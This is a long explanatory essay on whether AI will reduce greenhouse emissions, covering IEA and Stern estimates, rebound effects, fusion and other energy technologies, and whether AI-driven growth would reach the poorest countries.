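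Using 1% more renewable energy would save 0.12 Gt by 2035, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's 2025 report. At that rate, saving 1.8 Gt would take an increase of about 15%. The comparison is rough because the 0.12 Gt and 1.8 Gt figures are based on different assumptions, but it suggests that the saving depends mainly on how much AI can improve the use of renewables.

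In road transport, most of the saving comes from people sharing cars, which would reduce the distance driven. The rest comes from AI helping to design cheaper batteries and choose better places for chargers, which Stern and colleagues think would raise electric car adoption by 25–28 percentage points.

They compare these savings with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 Gt from data centres. Even their lowest estimate of the savings is twice their highest estimate of these emissions. But they leave out rebound effects, where greater efficiency leads people to consume more, and AI's use in high-emission activities such as finding and extracting oil. Counting both would reduce the net savings.

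Other omissions make the estimate too low. It covers only three sectors and ignores any help that AI gives to investors or policymakers. Stern and colleagues also point out that some rebounds could be good for the climate, for example if the saved energy were used to remove carbon from the air. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because Systemiq holds the underlying data and does not publish it.

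### A smaller estimate, and slow adoption

The IEA's estimate is smaller and assumes no breakthroughs. In its Widespread Adoption Case, industry, transport and buildings use existing AI applications widely by 2035, which saves 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide that year. One chapter of the IEA's 2025 report gives this as around 4% of energy emissions, but Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes around 5% from the same report. The two percentages may refer to different totals, since 1.4 Gt is 4% of 35 Gt and 5% of 28 Gt.

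The IEA's estimate overlaps with Stern's mainly in road transport. It covers industry, transport and buildings, so it would miss most of what AI might save by helping the grid use more wind and solar power. It also counts only carbon dioxide from energy, so replacing food from cows with food from plants would hardly affect it. The two totals therefore neither confirm nor contradict each other.

The IEA's 1.4 Gt is an estimate of what wide adoption of AI could save, not a forecast. The agency warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure such adoption, and that without better conditions the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Axios also quotes the agency as saying that the savings would be "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

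A year later, Spencer and colleagues found that most of the successes were still individual projects. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many also lack the data. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10–15% of its gas meters are smart meters, which record consumption digitally. Security rules stop many grid operators from sharing data or letting an AI model control equipment.

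Some companies have little financial reason to use AI to cut emissions. In many places, regulators let a utility earn a set return on what it invests in physical equipment. A utility that builds a new power line for $100 million may earn more than one that spends $5 million on software to add the same capacity to its existing lines, even though software is much cheaper for customers. Regulators could change this incentive, but a more capable AI model would not.

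Investors have also shown little interest in this use of AI. In RiEnergia, the IEA's staff reported that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups went to those with an AI-related focus. By contrast, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly to provide computing that already has paying customers.

### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of it. Suppose AI cuts a delivery company's fuel use by 10% per kilometre, and the lower cost leads it to drive 3% further. Its total fuel use falls by only 7.3%, so this rebound cancels about a quarter of the saving.

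Some rebounds could be much larger. A self-driving car adds to emissions if its passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, even if it chooses an efficient route. AI can also make oil and gas cheaper to produce. If cheaper fuel raised world emissions by 1%, that would add 0.35 Gt a year, as much as the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035.

AI's own electricity use shows a similar pattern. Each task takes far less energy than it did a year ago, but AI data centres use more electricity in total because people use AI more often and for harder tasks.

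The IEA considers rebound effects decisive for whether AI helps the climate on balance. It has estimated the rebound from lower energy prices, but its 2025 report gives no upper limit for rebound effects as a whole because they are hard to predict. Any claim about the net effect is therefore uncertain, including the comparison of 1.4 Gt with 0.35 Gt.

### The break-even point

Even so, the two figures show how much adoption it would take for AI to start saving emissions on balance:

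break-even adoption = data-centre emissions / (full potential saving × (1 − rebound))

With emissions of 0.35 Gt, a potential saving of 1.4 Gt and no rebound, 25% of the savings in the Widespread Adoption Case would have to happen before AI cut emissions overall. The rebounds of 30% and 50% in this table are illustrations, not IEA estimates.

| Data-centre emissions in 2035 | No rebound | 30% rebound | 50% rebound |
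|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 Gt | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| 0.5 Gt | 36% | 51% | 71% |

The threshold is too high in one respect, because it includes emissions from all data centres, even those used for other purposes, such as storing photographs. If AI accounted for half of the 0.35 Gt, the threshold without a rebound would be 12.5%.

It is too low in another way, because it covers only one year. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, and data centres are already emitting it while most of the savings have yet to begin. Suppose data-centre emissions rise steadily from 0.18 Gt in 2025 to 0.35 Gt in 2035, while AI's savings rise steadily from zero to 0.35 Gt. The two would be equal in 2035, but over the decade data centres would have emitted about 0.9 Gt more than AI saved. To break even over the whole period, savings would have to reach 0.53 Gt in 2035, or 38% of the potential.

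The calculation also leaves out economic growth. Using projections by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Spencer and colleagues estimate that AI could make the world economy 1.3–3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be, and raise energy demand by 0.9–2.6%. (The report's summary gives a wider range of 1–4%.) If emissions rose from their 2024 level by the same percentages as energy demand, growth would add about 0.3 to 0.9 Gt. Including these emissions raises the 25% threshold to between 48% and 90%.

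That probably overstates the problem, because the extra growth would mostly come from services in rich countries, and services use relatively little energy. Spencer and colleagues also warn against adding these effects into a single net figure, because they trust their projections for data centres much more than their estimates of the savings or of the effect of growth. The sum is still useful as a check on confident claims, because it shows that growth could matter more for the climate than data centres do.

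The energy savings from AI would be small compared with the extra demand from much faster economic growth. In RAND's simulation, AI that could replace people completely raised annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Since 2000, energy demand has grown a little more than half as fast as the world economy. If that ratio held, a decade of that extra growth would raise energy demand by about a quarter, while the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case would save about 3% of final energy use. Anyone who expects AI to bring both very fast growth and a stable climate therefore has to explain where the clean energy will come from.

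### Chatbots and older AI

AI systems differ greatly in how much computing power they need, though discussions of AI and climate often treat them as one technology. The AI software that runs a heating system is usually a small program trained on data from buildings, and it needs very little computing power. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, needs far more to produce text, images or video, and it accounts for most of the growth in data centres.

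In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a review commissioned by campaign groups, the clean-energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) examined how often people blur this distinction. He searched eight prominent sources, including two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications by Google and Microsoft, and collected 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. He found that 97% of the claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, which includes programs that make predictions or recognise images, as well as generative tools trained for a narrow purpose. Only four claims concerned general chatbots and similar products, and all came from one Microsoft document of 2023.

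The evidence behind the claims was often poor. Only 26% cited published academic research, while 29% relied on corporate publications and 36% cited nothing. Joshi traced one claim in the IEA's report, that AI can avoid up to half of the waste in construction materials, to the website of a company that sells cost estimates. The website offered no data to support the claim.

He also traced Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, which it had made for years, to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG. BCG had extrapolated the figure from its experience with clients. Google was still using it in April 2025, in policy proposals for the European Union. Stern and colleagues separately criticise a later study by Google and BCG that gives the same range, because it was not peer reviewed, did not fully explain its methods and came from companies that sell AI.

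Another of Joshi's examples is a Google tool that maps how much sunlight falls on roofs. Google reported that the tool would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions through solar panels installed in 2024. But that figure covers everything the panels save, and many owners would have installed them without the map. If one owner in twenty had installed panels because of the tool, it would account for 0.3 million tonnes of the savings, which is still far more than the roughly 1,000 tonnes that Google says were emitted in running it.

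Joshi's count has limits too. A claim without a citation may still be true, and the count weights trivial and important claims equally. He also examined only written claims, not the models behind the estimates from Stern's group and the IEA. His results are a good reason to distrust companies' lists of success stories, but they do not show that the 1.4 Gt estimate is wrong.

Joshi concludes that a net climate benefit from AI is "utterly implausible", because the benefits and the harms come from different technologies. That doesn't follow, since AI as a whole would still have cut emissions if older AI had saved 1 Gt and generative AI had added 0.3 Gt. It does follow that a company cannot justify its chatbot's emissions by pointing to savings that would happen without the chatbot.

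A fair assessment of generative AI would compare a world that has it with one that has only the older tools. Suppose the older tools alone would save 0.5 Gt of emissions in 2035, and adding generative AI would raise the savings to 0.7 Gt. Generative AI would then account for only 0.2 Gt of the savings, and if it also caused 0.25 Gt of emissions, total emissions would be 0.05 Gt lower without it.

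Generative AI might do better than that, because the two technologies are becoming harder to tell apart. Spencer and colleagues note that methods developed for chatbots have improved predictions of how materials behave, and that energy researchers and grid operators increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to work with data and documents. Coding agents might also help with the shortage of digital skills, for example by writing software that connects an old building's boilers and sensors to an energy management system. If they made the older tools easy to install, they could save a good deal of energy without any new inventions.

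## Could AI-invented energy technology arrive in time to limit warming?

Even wide use of existing AI applications would cut emissions from burning fuel by only a few per cent. Hassabis and Amodei expect far more from future inventions, such as practical fusion power, better batteries and cheap ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. AI could probably speed up research on all of these. But warming depends on how soon the results replace existing power stations, furnaces and cattle, which takes construction, money and permits as well as knowledge.

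### The case for a technical way out

Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he doubts countries will "get collective action together quick enough". He therefore sees no way to solve climate change except more technology, including new kinds of energy that AI helps to develop. He compares AI to the cavalry and says he would be very worried about society if he didn't know AI was coming.

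His pessimism about politics has some support. The IEA's 2026 outlook puts warming in 2100 at about 2.9°C under current policies and 2.5°C under announced ones, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026) reports that emissions would stay near 38 Gt a year until 2050 under current policies. Still, politics has achieved something. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions over the past decade while growing, up from 22 in the decade before.

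New technology may still need collective action. Amodei observes that individuals usually adopt useful technologies eventually, while those that stall, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective decisions. For example, a family can choose to buy an electric car, but charging it requires power lines that the family can't build itself. Hassabis also told Perrigo that he loses sleep over whether countries and companies will cooperate on AI, which he thought might reach human level in five to ten years. If governments are too slow to cooperate on climate, it is optimistic to expect them to cooperate on AI in less time.

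Amodei makes a milder argument, in which he expects cheaper climate policy to render "many of the objections moot". The argument doesn't depend on political failure or working fusion. A government should meet less resistance if it has to ask voters for half as much money, and modest improvements to existing technology would help.

### Why the date matters

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted causes about 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The world emits a little over 40 billion tonnes a year, including emissions from clearing forests.

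Suppose the world starts replacing its sources of carbon dioxide today, at an even pace, and finishes in 30 years. Emissions fall from 40 Gt a year to zero, so they average 20 Gt a year and add up to 600 Gt, which causes 0.27°C of further warming. If the replacement takes 15 years, the total is 300 Gt, or 0.14°C. Each year of delay before the replacement starts adds another 40 Gt, or about 0.02°C.

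According to CSIRO, the world can emit only 150 Gt more for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 510 Gt more to stay below 1.7°C. Emissions during even the 15-year replacement would be twice the 1.5°C budget. An invention that arrives in the 2030s can help meet the 1.5°C limit only by helping to bring temperatures back down after they exceed it.

Waiting for a better technology can still reduce cumulative emissions, but only if each year of waiting shortens the replacement by more than two years. An invention that cuts the replacement time from 30 years to 15 is therefore worth waiting for only if it arrives within seven and a half years. Even one that replaced everything overnight would have to arrive within 15 years.

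Existing equipment makes fast replacement harder. Coal plants often run for 40 years or more, and their owners have already paid to build them. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant would cost $70 per megawatt-hour, including $35 for fuel and operation. Electricity from a new clean plant would have to cost less than $70 to stop somebody from building the coal plant, but less than $35 to persuade the owner of an existing one to close it for financial reasons alone. The world can replace everything in 15 years only if the new technology is extremely cheap or governments pay for or order early closures.

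### Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy without emitting carbon dioxide. The most studied type of fusion machine, the tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma, a gas of charged particles, at more than 100 million degrees. The plasma twists and wobbles, and if it touches the wall, it cools and the reaction stops.

AI is already useful for controlling the plasma. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a program in a simulator, then used it to control a real tokamak in Lausanne. The program adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several chosen shapes. Two years later a team led from Princeton used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer away from it. DeepMind now also works with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company,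 using simulations to find good settings for the company's SPARC machine before it runs.

Controlling the plasma is only one of the obstacles to fusion power. Most designs burn tritium, a form of hydrogen so scarce that a power plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. The reaction also releases fast neutrons that damage the reactor walls. Engineers can use AI to propose tougher alloys, but they must expose samples to intense neutrons for years to find out whether the alloys last. No existing neutron source quite reproduces the conditions in a power plant.

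No fusion plant supplies a grid yet. Since 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California has repeatedly got more energy out of its fuel than its lasers delivered, but the first success released about 3 megajoules while the lasers drew around 300 from the grid. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in January 2026 that it had installed the first of 18 main magnets in SPARC, its demonstration reactor, and planned to switch the reactor on in 2027. ITER, the international project in France, does not plan to burn tritium until 2039.

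Suppose AI produces a perfect fusion power plant design in 2030. If a demonstration plant takes seven years to build and test, and factories for the parts take three more, commercial plants might open in 2040. If they then supplied 0.1% of the world's electricity, which is about four large plants, and their output doubled every two years, they would need another 18 years to supply half. So knowledge is the bottleneck for fusion today, but construction time would soon become the bottleneck instead. Révolution Énergétique likewise gives fusion very little chance of mattering to the world's energy mix in the next few decades.

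The technology might not make energy cheap either. Hassabis told Perrigo that energy should cost "basically zero" if AI helped to solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, but the main cost of fusion power would probably be building the plant. A plant that cost $6,000 per kilowatt, ran 90% of the time and had to return 8% of that cost to investors each year would produce electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if the fuel and staff were free.

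### Batteries, solar cells and hot rock

Better batteries and solar cells could spread much sooner, because factories already make billions of similar products. IEA's *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape* (2026) lists sodium-ion batteries and perovskite solar cells among the fields that advanced in 2025. Sodium is far more abundant than lithium, though sodium-ion batteries store less energy per kilogram. Perovskites are crystals that manufacturers can layer on silicon to capture more sunlight, but heat, moisture and light degrade them.

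AI can suggest new materials for batteries and solar panels, and GNoME has already produced more candidates than chemists can make. Finding out which ones last is the slow part. A battery charged once a day for ten years goes through 3,650 cycles, and a solar panel has to survive some 25 years on a roof. AI may shorten these tests too. In 2019 researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute used data from the first 100 cycles of lithium-ion cells to predict their lifetimes, which in some cases exceeded 2,000 cycles, with an error of about 9%. Predicting the lifetime of a completely new chemistry is harder, since nobody has data from older cells of that type to train the program on.

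Cheaper panels would no longer help solar power much. If panels make up a fifth of the cost of a solar farm, even free panels would cut that cost by only 20%. More efficient panels would save more, because the farm would need less land, steel and labour for the same output, but the grid is now the larger bottleneck.

Lithium-ion batteries also show how long an invention used to take. According to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), governments funded the first research in the 1970s, and the British government paid for the first patent in 1981. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that electric cars will make up 27% of world car sales in 2026. AI might have shortened the early research a great deal. But much of the later improvement came from markets that government policy helped create, and faster research would not have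 created that demand.

Enhanced geothermal power depends more on drilling than on discovery. Engineers drill several kilometres into hot rock, crack it with high-pressure water, and pump water through the cracks to bring up the heat. Unlike solar panels, these plants can run day and night. AI helps to choose sites and interpret underground vibrations, which is valuable because a badly placed well can waste millions of dollars. The IEA reports that governments paid for nearly all the early work, from the 1970s to the 2010s, and that large private investments are now beginning. The main bottleneck is cost, followed by getting permission, because the method can cause earthquakes. One project set off a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near Pohang in South Korea in 2017.

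### Carbon removal and meat substitutes

Machines for direct air capture pass air over a chemical that binds carbon dioxide, then heat the chemical to release the gas for burial. Physics sets a minimum for the energy this takes, which depends on how thinly the gas is spread through the air:

minimum energy per molecule-count (mole) = *R* × *T* × ln(1/*x*)

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the temperature and *x* is the share of carbon dioxide in the air, which CSIRO puts at 427.7 parts per million. At room temperature, the minimum is about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Existing designs need very roughly 2,000, so AI has a lot of room to find better chemicals, and lack of knowledge is one of the bottlenecks.

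Cost is a larger obstacle. In the IEA's path to net zero emissions by 2050, warming peaks at about 1.7°C and falls below 1.5°C by 2100. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt of CO2, lowering the temperature by 0.2°C through carbon removal alone would mean removing about 440 Gt. At 10 Gt a year, this would take 44 years and, with today's designs, use energy each year equal to about 60% of the world's current annual electricity output. At $100 a tonne, far below current prices for direct air capture, it would cost $44 trillion in total.

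Nobody makes money from removing carbon from the air unless a government or a volunteer pays for it. A cheaper machine would lower the cost, but countries would still have to agree on who pays. Carbon removal fits Hassabis's argument poorly because it needs collective action more than almost any other technology. Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* quotes the agency's warning that the removal technologies are "currently unproven at large scale".

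AI may be able to help more quickly with substitutes for meat and dairy. Stern and colleagues, whose estimate depends heavily on these substitutes, think AlphaFold could speed up the search for suitable proteins. A tasting panel can judge a recipe in an afternoon, so food designers get feedback much faster than designers of reactor walls do. Taste and cost hold back plant-based products. Producers of meat grown from animal cells also need large, expensive sterile tanks and permission to sell it. Italy banned such meat in 2023 and Florida in 2024, before it was cheap enough to threaten many farmers.

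### The technology that already exists

Critics of the invention argument reply that the world already has most of the technology it needs. In 2021 John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, said that half of the emissions cuts would come from technologies "we don't yet have", which restarted an old dispute among climate campaigners, according to Grist's *New IEA report spells out what it'll take*. In the IEA's first net-zero scenario, published that year, technologies not yet on the market provided nearly half of the cuts needed in 2050. That share had fallen to around 35% by the IEA's 2023 update.

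Most of these technologies have already been invented and exist as prototypes or demonstration plants, though they are not yet on the market. The 35% figure is for 2050. Up to 2035, about two-thirds of the cuts come from cleaner power stations and from replacing fuel with electricity, according to the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025).

The Energy Transitions Commission's *Clean electricity supplied 40% of new energy demand in 2025* (2026) divides today's emissions in a similar way. Switching to clean electricity could eliminate about 60%, mainly from power generation and road transport, at little or no extra cost. The other 40%, from sources such as aviation, shipping, heavy industry and farming, needs solutions that cost more or are still at an early stage. AI's inventions would matter most for this second group. Fusion, the favourite example, would mainly produce electricity, which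 addresses the first group, but it could help with the second if it supplied cheap heat to factories or power for carbon removal.

In the first group, the grid is often the bottleneck. The commission reports that roughly 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection in the United States, and that China wasted nearly 10% of its wind and solar output in the first half of 2026 because the grid could not take it. The IEA's net-zero path requires about 30 million kilometres of new power lines by 2035. AI can speed up the paperwork, and in 2025 Google and PJM, the largest American grid operator, began building AI tools to process connection requests. But people still have to build the lines and get permission from those who live beside them.

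Money is another obstacle. Stern and colleagues point out that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Solar panels were available, but lenders considered many of the projects too risky. AI might improve their risk estimates, but it would not remove the risk that a utility fails to pay its bills.

Solar power supports the invention argument well. Panels became so cheap that governments with little interest in the climate now want them. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* finds that in 2025 the world was already installing solar panels and batteries at roughly the rate that the first net-zero scenario had set for 2030. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2025, about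 seven times what the IEA thinks existing AI applications could save in 2035.

The oil crisis of 2026 had a similar effect. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz, many countries revised their energy plans to favour power they can produce at home, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). This supports Amodei's view that prices can change politics, although in this case oil became less secure and more expensive while clean technology stayed much the same.

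However, solar panels became cheap only after governments had subsidised them for decades and manufacturers had learned to cut costs by making them in large numbers. Cheap panels have also not been enough to reduce total energy emissions by much. According to the Energy Transitions Commission, clean electricity met only 40% of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025, and fossil fuels met the rest.

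### Dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet without reducing carbon dioxide. The best-known proposal is to spray tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo put similar particles there in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. AI could help scientists design particles that damage the ozone layer less, predict the effects on rainfall in each region, and adjust the spraying as measurements come in. Better models would also help people who want to show that solar geoengineering is too dangerous.

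The spraying is the one proposal here that might work without collective action, which is much of what makes it frightening. A single large country could probably afford it. If the rains then failed in a neighbouring country, the neighbour might blame the spraying. Even with an excellent model, people would still have to decide how much drought in one country is acceptable to prevent heatwaves in another. The spraying would also have to continue for as long as carbon dioxide stayed high, because if it stopped, most of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. Governments are far from deciding who would be in charge. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, they could not even agree to set up a group of experts on the subject.

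### Does waiting for AI excuse delay?

Some critics worry that the promise of better technology gives politicians a reason to do less now. Hassabis does not argue against building solar farms, but if collective action is bound to come too late, a minister may reasonably wonder why it is worth paying for. It is hard to measure whether people reason this way, though the arithmetic of cumulative emissions shows how much warming the delay would add if they did.

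Suppose AI's inventions arrive in ten years and let the world replace its sources of carbon dioxide twice as fast. Without these inventions, full replacement takes 30 years.

| What the world does | Further emissions (Gt) | Further warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Starts now, and the inventions arrive | 467 | 0.21 |
| Starts now, and they never arrive | 600 | 0.27 |
| Waits ten years, and they arrive | 700 | 0.32 |
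| Waits ten years, and they never arrive | 1,000 | 0.45 |

The world would warm less if it started cutting emissions now without the inventions than if it waited and got them. Even certainty that AI will succeed is therefore no climate reason to wait. The inventions are still worth having, since they would save 133 Gt of emissions even if the world starts today.

A better argument for waiting is that AI may make emissions cheaper to cut. If cutting a tonne costs $200 today and AI will soon bring that down to $50, the same budget would cut four times as much later. This could justify postponing large-scale spending on clean aviation fuel, for example. The argument does not apply to the roughly 60% of emissions that the Energy Transitions Commission thinks the world could cut at little or no extra cost.

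Even for the expensive technologies, somebody has to build the first plants, because engineers learn from them and an AI system would need their data to improve the next design. According to the IEA, several of the first large projects for near-zero-emissions steel and direct air capture have already needed emergency funding or had to cut jobs as costs rose and policies became uncertain. If these projects close while investors wait for a better design, that design will probably take longer to arrive.

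## Would AI-driven growth reach the poorest countries?

AI could end extreme poverty on a large scale in three ways. Poor countries could use it to grow at least as fast as East Asia once did. Cheap technology could spread through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did. Or countries that get rich from AI could give money to poor people.

On present trends, 8.9% of the world's people will still live in extreme poverty in 2030, according to Inter Press Service's *Goal 1* (2026). Sherwood News reports that the number of people in extreme poverty fell by just over 1% from 2024 to 2025, compared with an average of 3% a year between 1990 and 2020.

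### Growth of 20% a year

Income per head in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year, compared with $75,000 in the United States. Amodei writes that in his "dream scenario", growth of 20% a year would bring the region within 5 to 10 years to the income per head China had when he wrote, about $13,000.

| Yearly growth of GDP | Yearly growth of population | Income per head after 5 years | After 10 years |
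|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | $2,800 | $4,100 |
| 20% | None | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% | 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |

His 20% is growth in total GDP, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so the last row fits his words best. In that row, Africans would have about a third of China's income per head after five years and about three-quarters after ten. He also expects much of the rest of the developing world to overtake today's United States. To do that in ten years at 20% growth, even with no population growth, a country would have to start at about $12,100 per head. China and Mexico are near that level, but India, at around $2,700, would reach only about $16,700. His claim is more plausible if incomes are adjusted for local prices, which are low in India.

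No large country has sustained anything close to 20% annual growth. China averaged about 10% a year for three decades, one of the best records in history. In 2008 a commission led by the economist Michael Spence found only 13 economies that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years since 1950, and Botswana was the only one in Africa. Guyana has averaged well over 20% since 2020, but it has fewer than a million people and had just begun pumping oil. Equatorial Guinea also grew extremely fast on oil in the 1990s, and most of its people stayed poor.

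Amodei attributes 10 of the 20 percentage points of growth to better economic decisions. He bases that figure on East Asia, where planners chose a few good policies, such as promoting exports. Those policies worked largely because they helped companies adopt foreign machines and methods. East Asia's 10% growth therefore already includes a great deal of growth from the spread of technology, so adding another 10 points for that spread partly counts it twice. The sum holds only if AI produces so much new technology that poor countries can absorb it twice as fast as South Korea or China did.

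Low-income countries would also have to pay for the investment that such growth requires. China invested around 40% of its output to grow by 10% a year, so each dollar invested added about 25 cents to yearly output. Low-income countries invest about 25% of their output, according to data in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. To grow by 20% a year at that rate of investment, they would need each dollar to add 80 cents, more than three times as much as in China. Foreign investors could supply more money, and AI could make each dollar more productive, but an increase that large would be unprecedented.

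Ending extreme poverty takes much less growth than the dream scenario. A person living on $2 a day needs a 50% rise in income to reach the $3 line, which takes a little over eight years if her income grows by 5% a year and 41 years if it grows by 1%. A few extra percentage points of growth in poor households' incomes would matter far more to her than record growth from mines and datacentres.

### Good advice and the people who have to take it

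Amodei suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or exceed East Asia's record. There is some historical support for this, because human experts have made serious mistakes about development. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) recall in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that advisers once told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, but the government built up industry instead. In 1969 the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted that Asia would never develop.

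Better judgement would clearly have helped a lot in these cases, but an AI might not have provided it. A system trained on the expert opinion of the 1960s might well have recommended rice too.

Amodei himself doubts that AI could plan a whole economy, and he thinks governments neither will nor should hand their economic policy over to it. He asks how poor countries could be persuaded to use AI advisers without losing the right to govern themselves. He also describes a vicious cycle in which corruption and poverty worsen each other.

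Corruption is the hardest of these problems for even a clever adviser to solve. A minister whose cousin owns the only cement importer already knows that competition would make houses cheaper, but he protects the monopoly because his family profits from it. AI could help auditors or journalists find overpriced contracts, but somebody would still have to be willing and able to prosecute.

### The factory ladder

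East Asian countries began by exporting clothes, toys and other simple goods that needed many low-paid workers. Korinek and Stiglitz explain that these exports gave them jobs, tax revenue, foreign currency and a chance to learn. They then moved up to more complex products, such as cars and electronics. Economists often describe this process as climbing a ladder, with cheap labour as the bottom rung.

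If robots run by AI can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Dhaka, a company has little reason to manufacture in Bangladesh and may prefer to be near its customers. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that growth led only by exports of labour-intensive goods "will no longer be available as a strategy of development". Services may not easily replace those exports. Schellekens (2025), a chief economist at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warns in the presentation *The Next Great Divergence* that AI also threatens call centres, which the Philippines and India used to develop their economies.

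Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show that a poor country could end up worse off in absolute terms, and not just further behind. Rich countries combine capital, *K*, with labour, *L*, much of which they buy from the poor country in the form of labour-intensive goods. World output and the wage are:

*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

wage = (1 − α) × *Y*/*L*

The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Automation raises α, which pushes the wage up by increasing world output and down by reducing labour's share of that output.

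Suppose there are three units of capital for each unit of labour, and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output rises by about 12%, but the wage falls by 7%, and so does the income of a country that lives by selling labour. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the same change raises output by 26% and the wage by 5%. For small changes, the wage falls whenever *K*/*L* is below *e*^(1/(1 − α)), or about 5.3 if α is 0.4. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the model's units do not correspond to real machines and workers.

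The fall in wages may not last. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, and the extra machines raise the demand for workers. In the basic model, wages end up higher than before. But Korinek and Stiglitz show that if production also needs a scarce resource, such as land or minerals, the owners of that resource can collect the gains and leave workers permanently poorer. AI could also hurt oil exporters by helping their customers use less oil.

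They wrote in 2021 and did not forecast how much anybody would lose. Their policy proposals include using AI to improve farming and services, which would give poor countries other ways to grow. A later study by Alonso and others, cited by Cerutti and colleagues, also found that robots could shrink developing countries' economies, especially if the robots replace unskilled workers.

The objection applies much more to some poor countries than to others. Bangladesh could lose income it has now. Most of the poorest African countries export few manufactured goods, so they would lose the chance to earn such income later, and their people would pay less for imported tools and clothes. Moving factories back to rich countries has also proved difficult so far. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, but closed both by 2020 and moved some of the technology to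 suppliers in Asia. Better robots could change that. A government now planning a garment industry has reason to worry about how long the opportunity will last, but no good reason yet to assume it has gone.

### How the IMF divides the gains

Cerutti and colleagues estimate what AI would do to each region's economy over ten years. They start with a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for the others:

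a country's gain = benchmark gain × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access

Exposure measures how much of a country's work AI could affect. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or work with their hands. Preparedness is a score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States gets 0.77 and Nigeria 0.34. Access covers chips, data and computing power. Because the factors multiply, a country with half the exposure and half the preparedness of the benchmark gets only a quarter of its productivity gain.

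They then put these gains into the IMF's model of world trade and investment, once with high productivity growth from AI and once with low. In both cases they assume every region has full access to AI.

| Region | Extra GDP after 10 years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and nearby | 3.0% | 1.0% |
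| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The poorest countries gain in every row, but the gap between them and rich countries widens. This is a milder worry than the absolute losses in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. For somebody on $2,000 a year, a 2.7% gain is $54, while a 5.4% gain on an American income of $75,000 is about $4,000. Amodei's dream scenario would make a poor economy about six times as large in the same ten years.

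Chips and data centres are concentrated in the United States, its partners and China, and the US government has restricted exports of the best chips. When Cerutti and colleagues assume that limited access halves the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, those countries' GDP gains shrink by about one percentage point on average. The US gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising each poor country's preparedness for AI to the level of the best-prepared country in its group would narrow the gap but not close it. Lack of electricity is a more basic obstacle, since about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none at home.

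The estimates are probably too low for the AI of 2026. They date from April 2025, before agents could do much long and difficult work, and even the high case assumes that AI raises American productivity by only 4.3% in a decade. The estimates also leave out unemployment, inequality within countries and any special benefit from combining AI with robots.

Exposure also counts only existing jobs. A village with no doctor scores low because it has no medical jobs for AI to improve, although a good AI medical adviser on a phone might be worth more there than in Boston. The IMF's method is therefore better at predicting who will gain from AI in offices than who will gain from services they never had.

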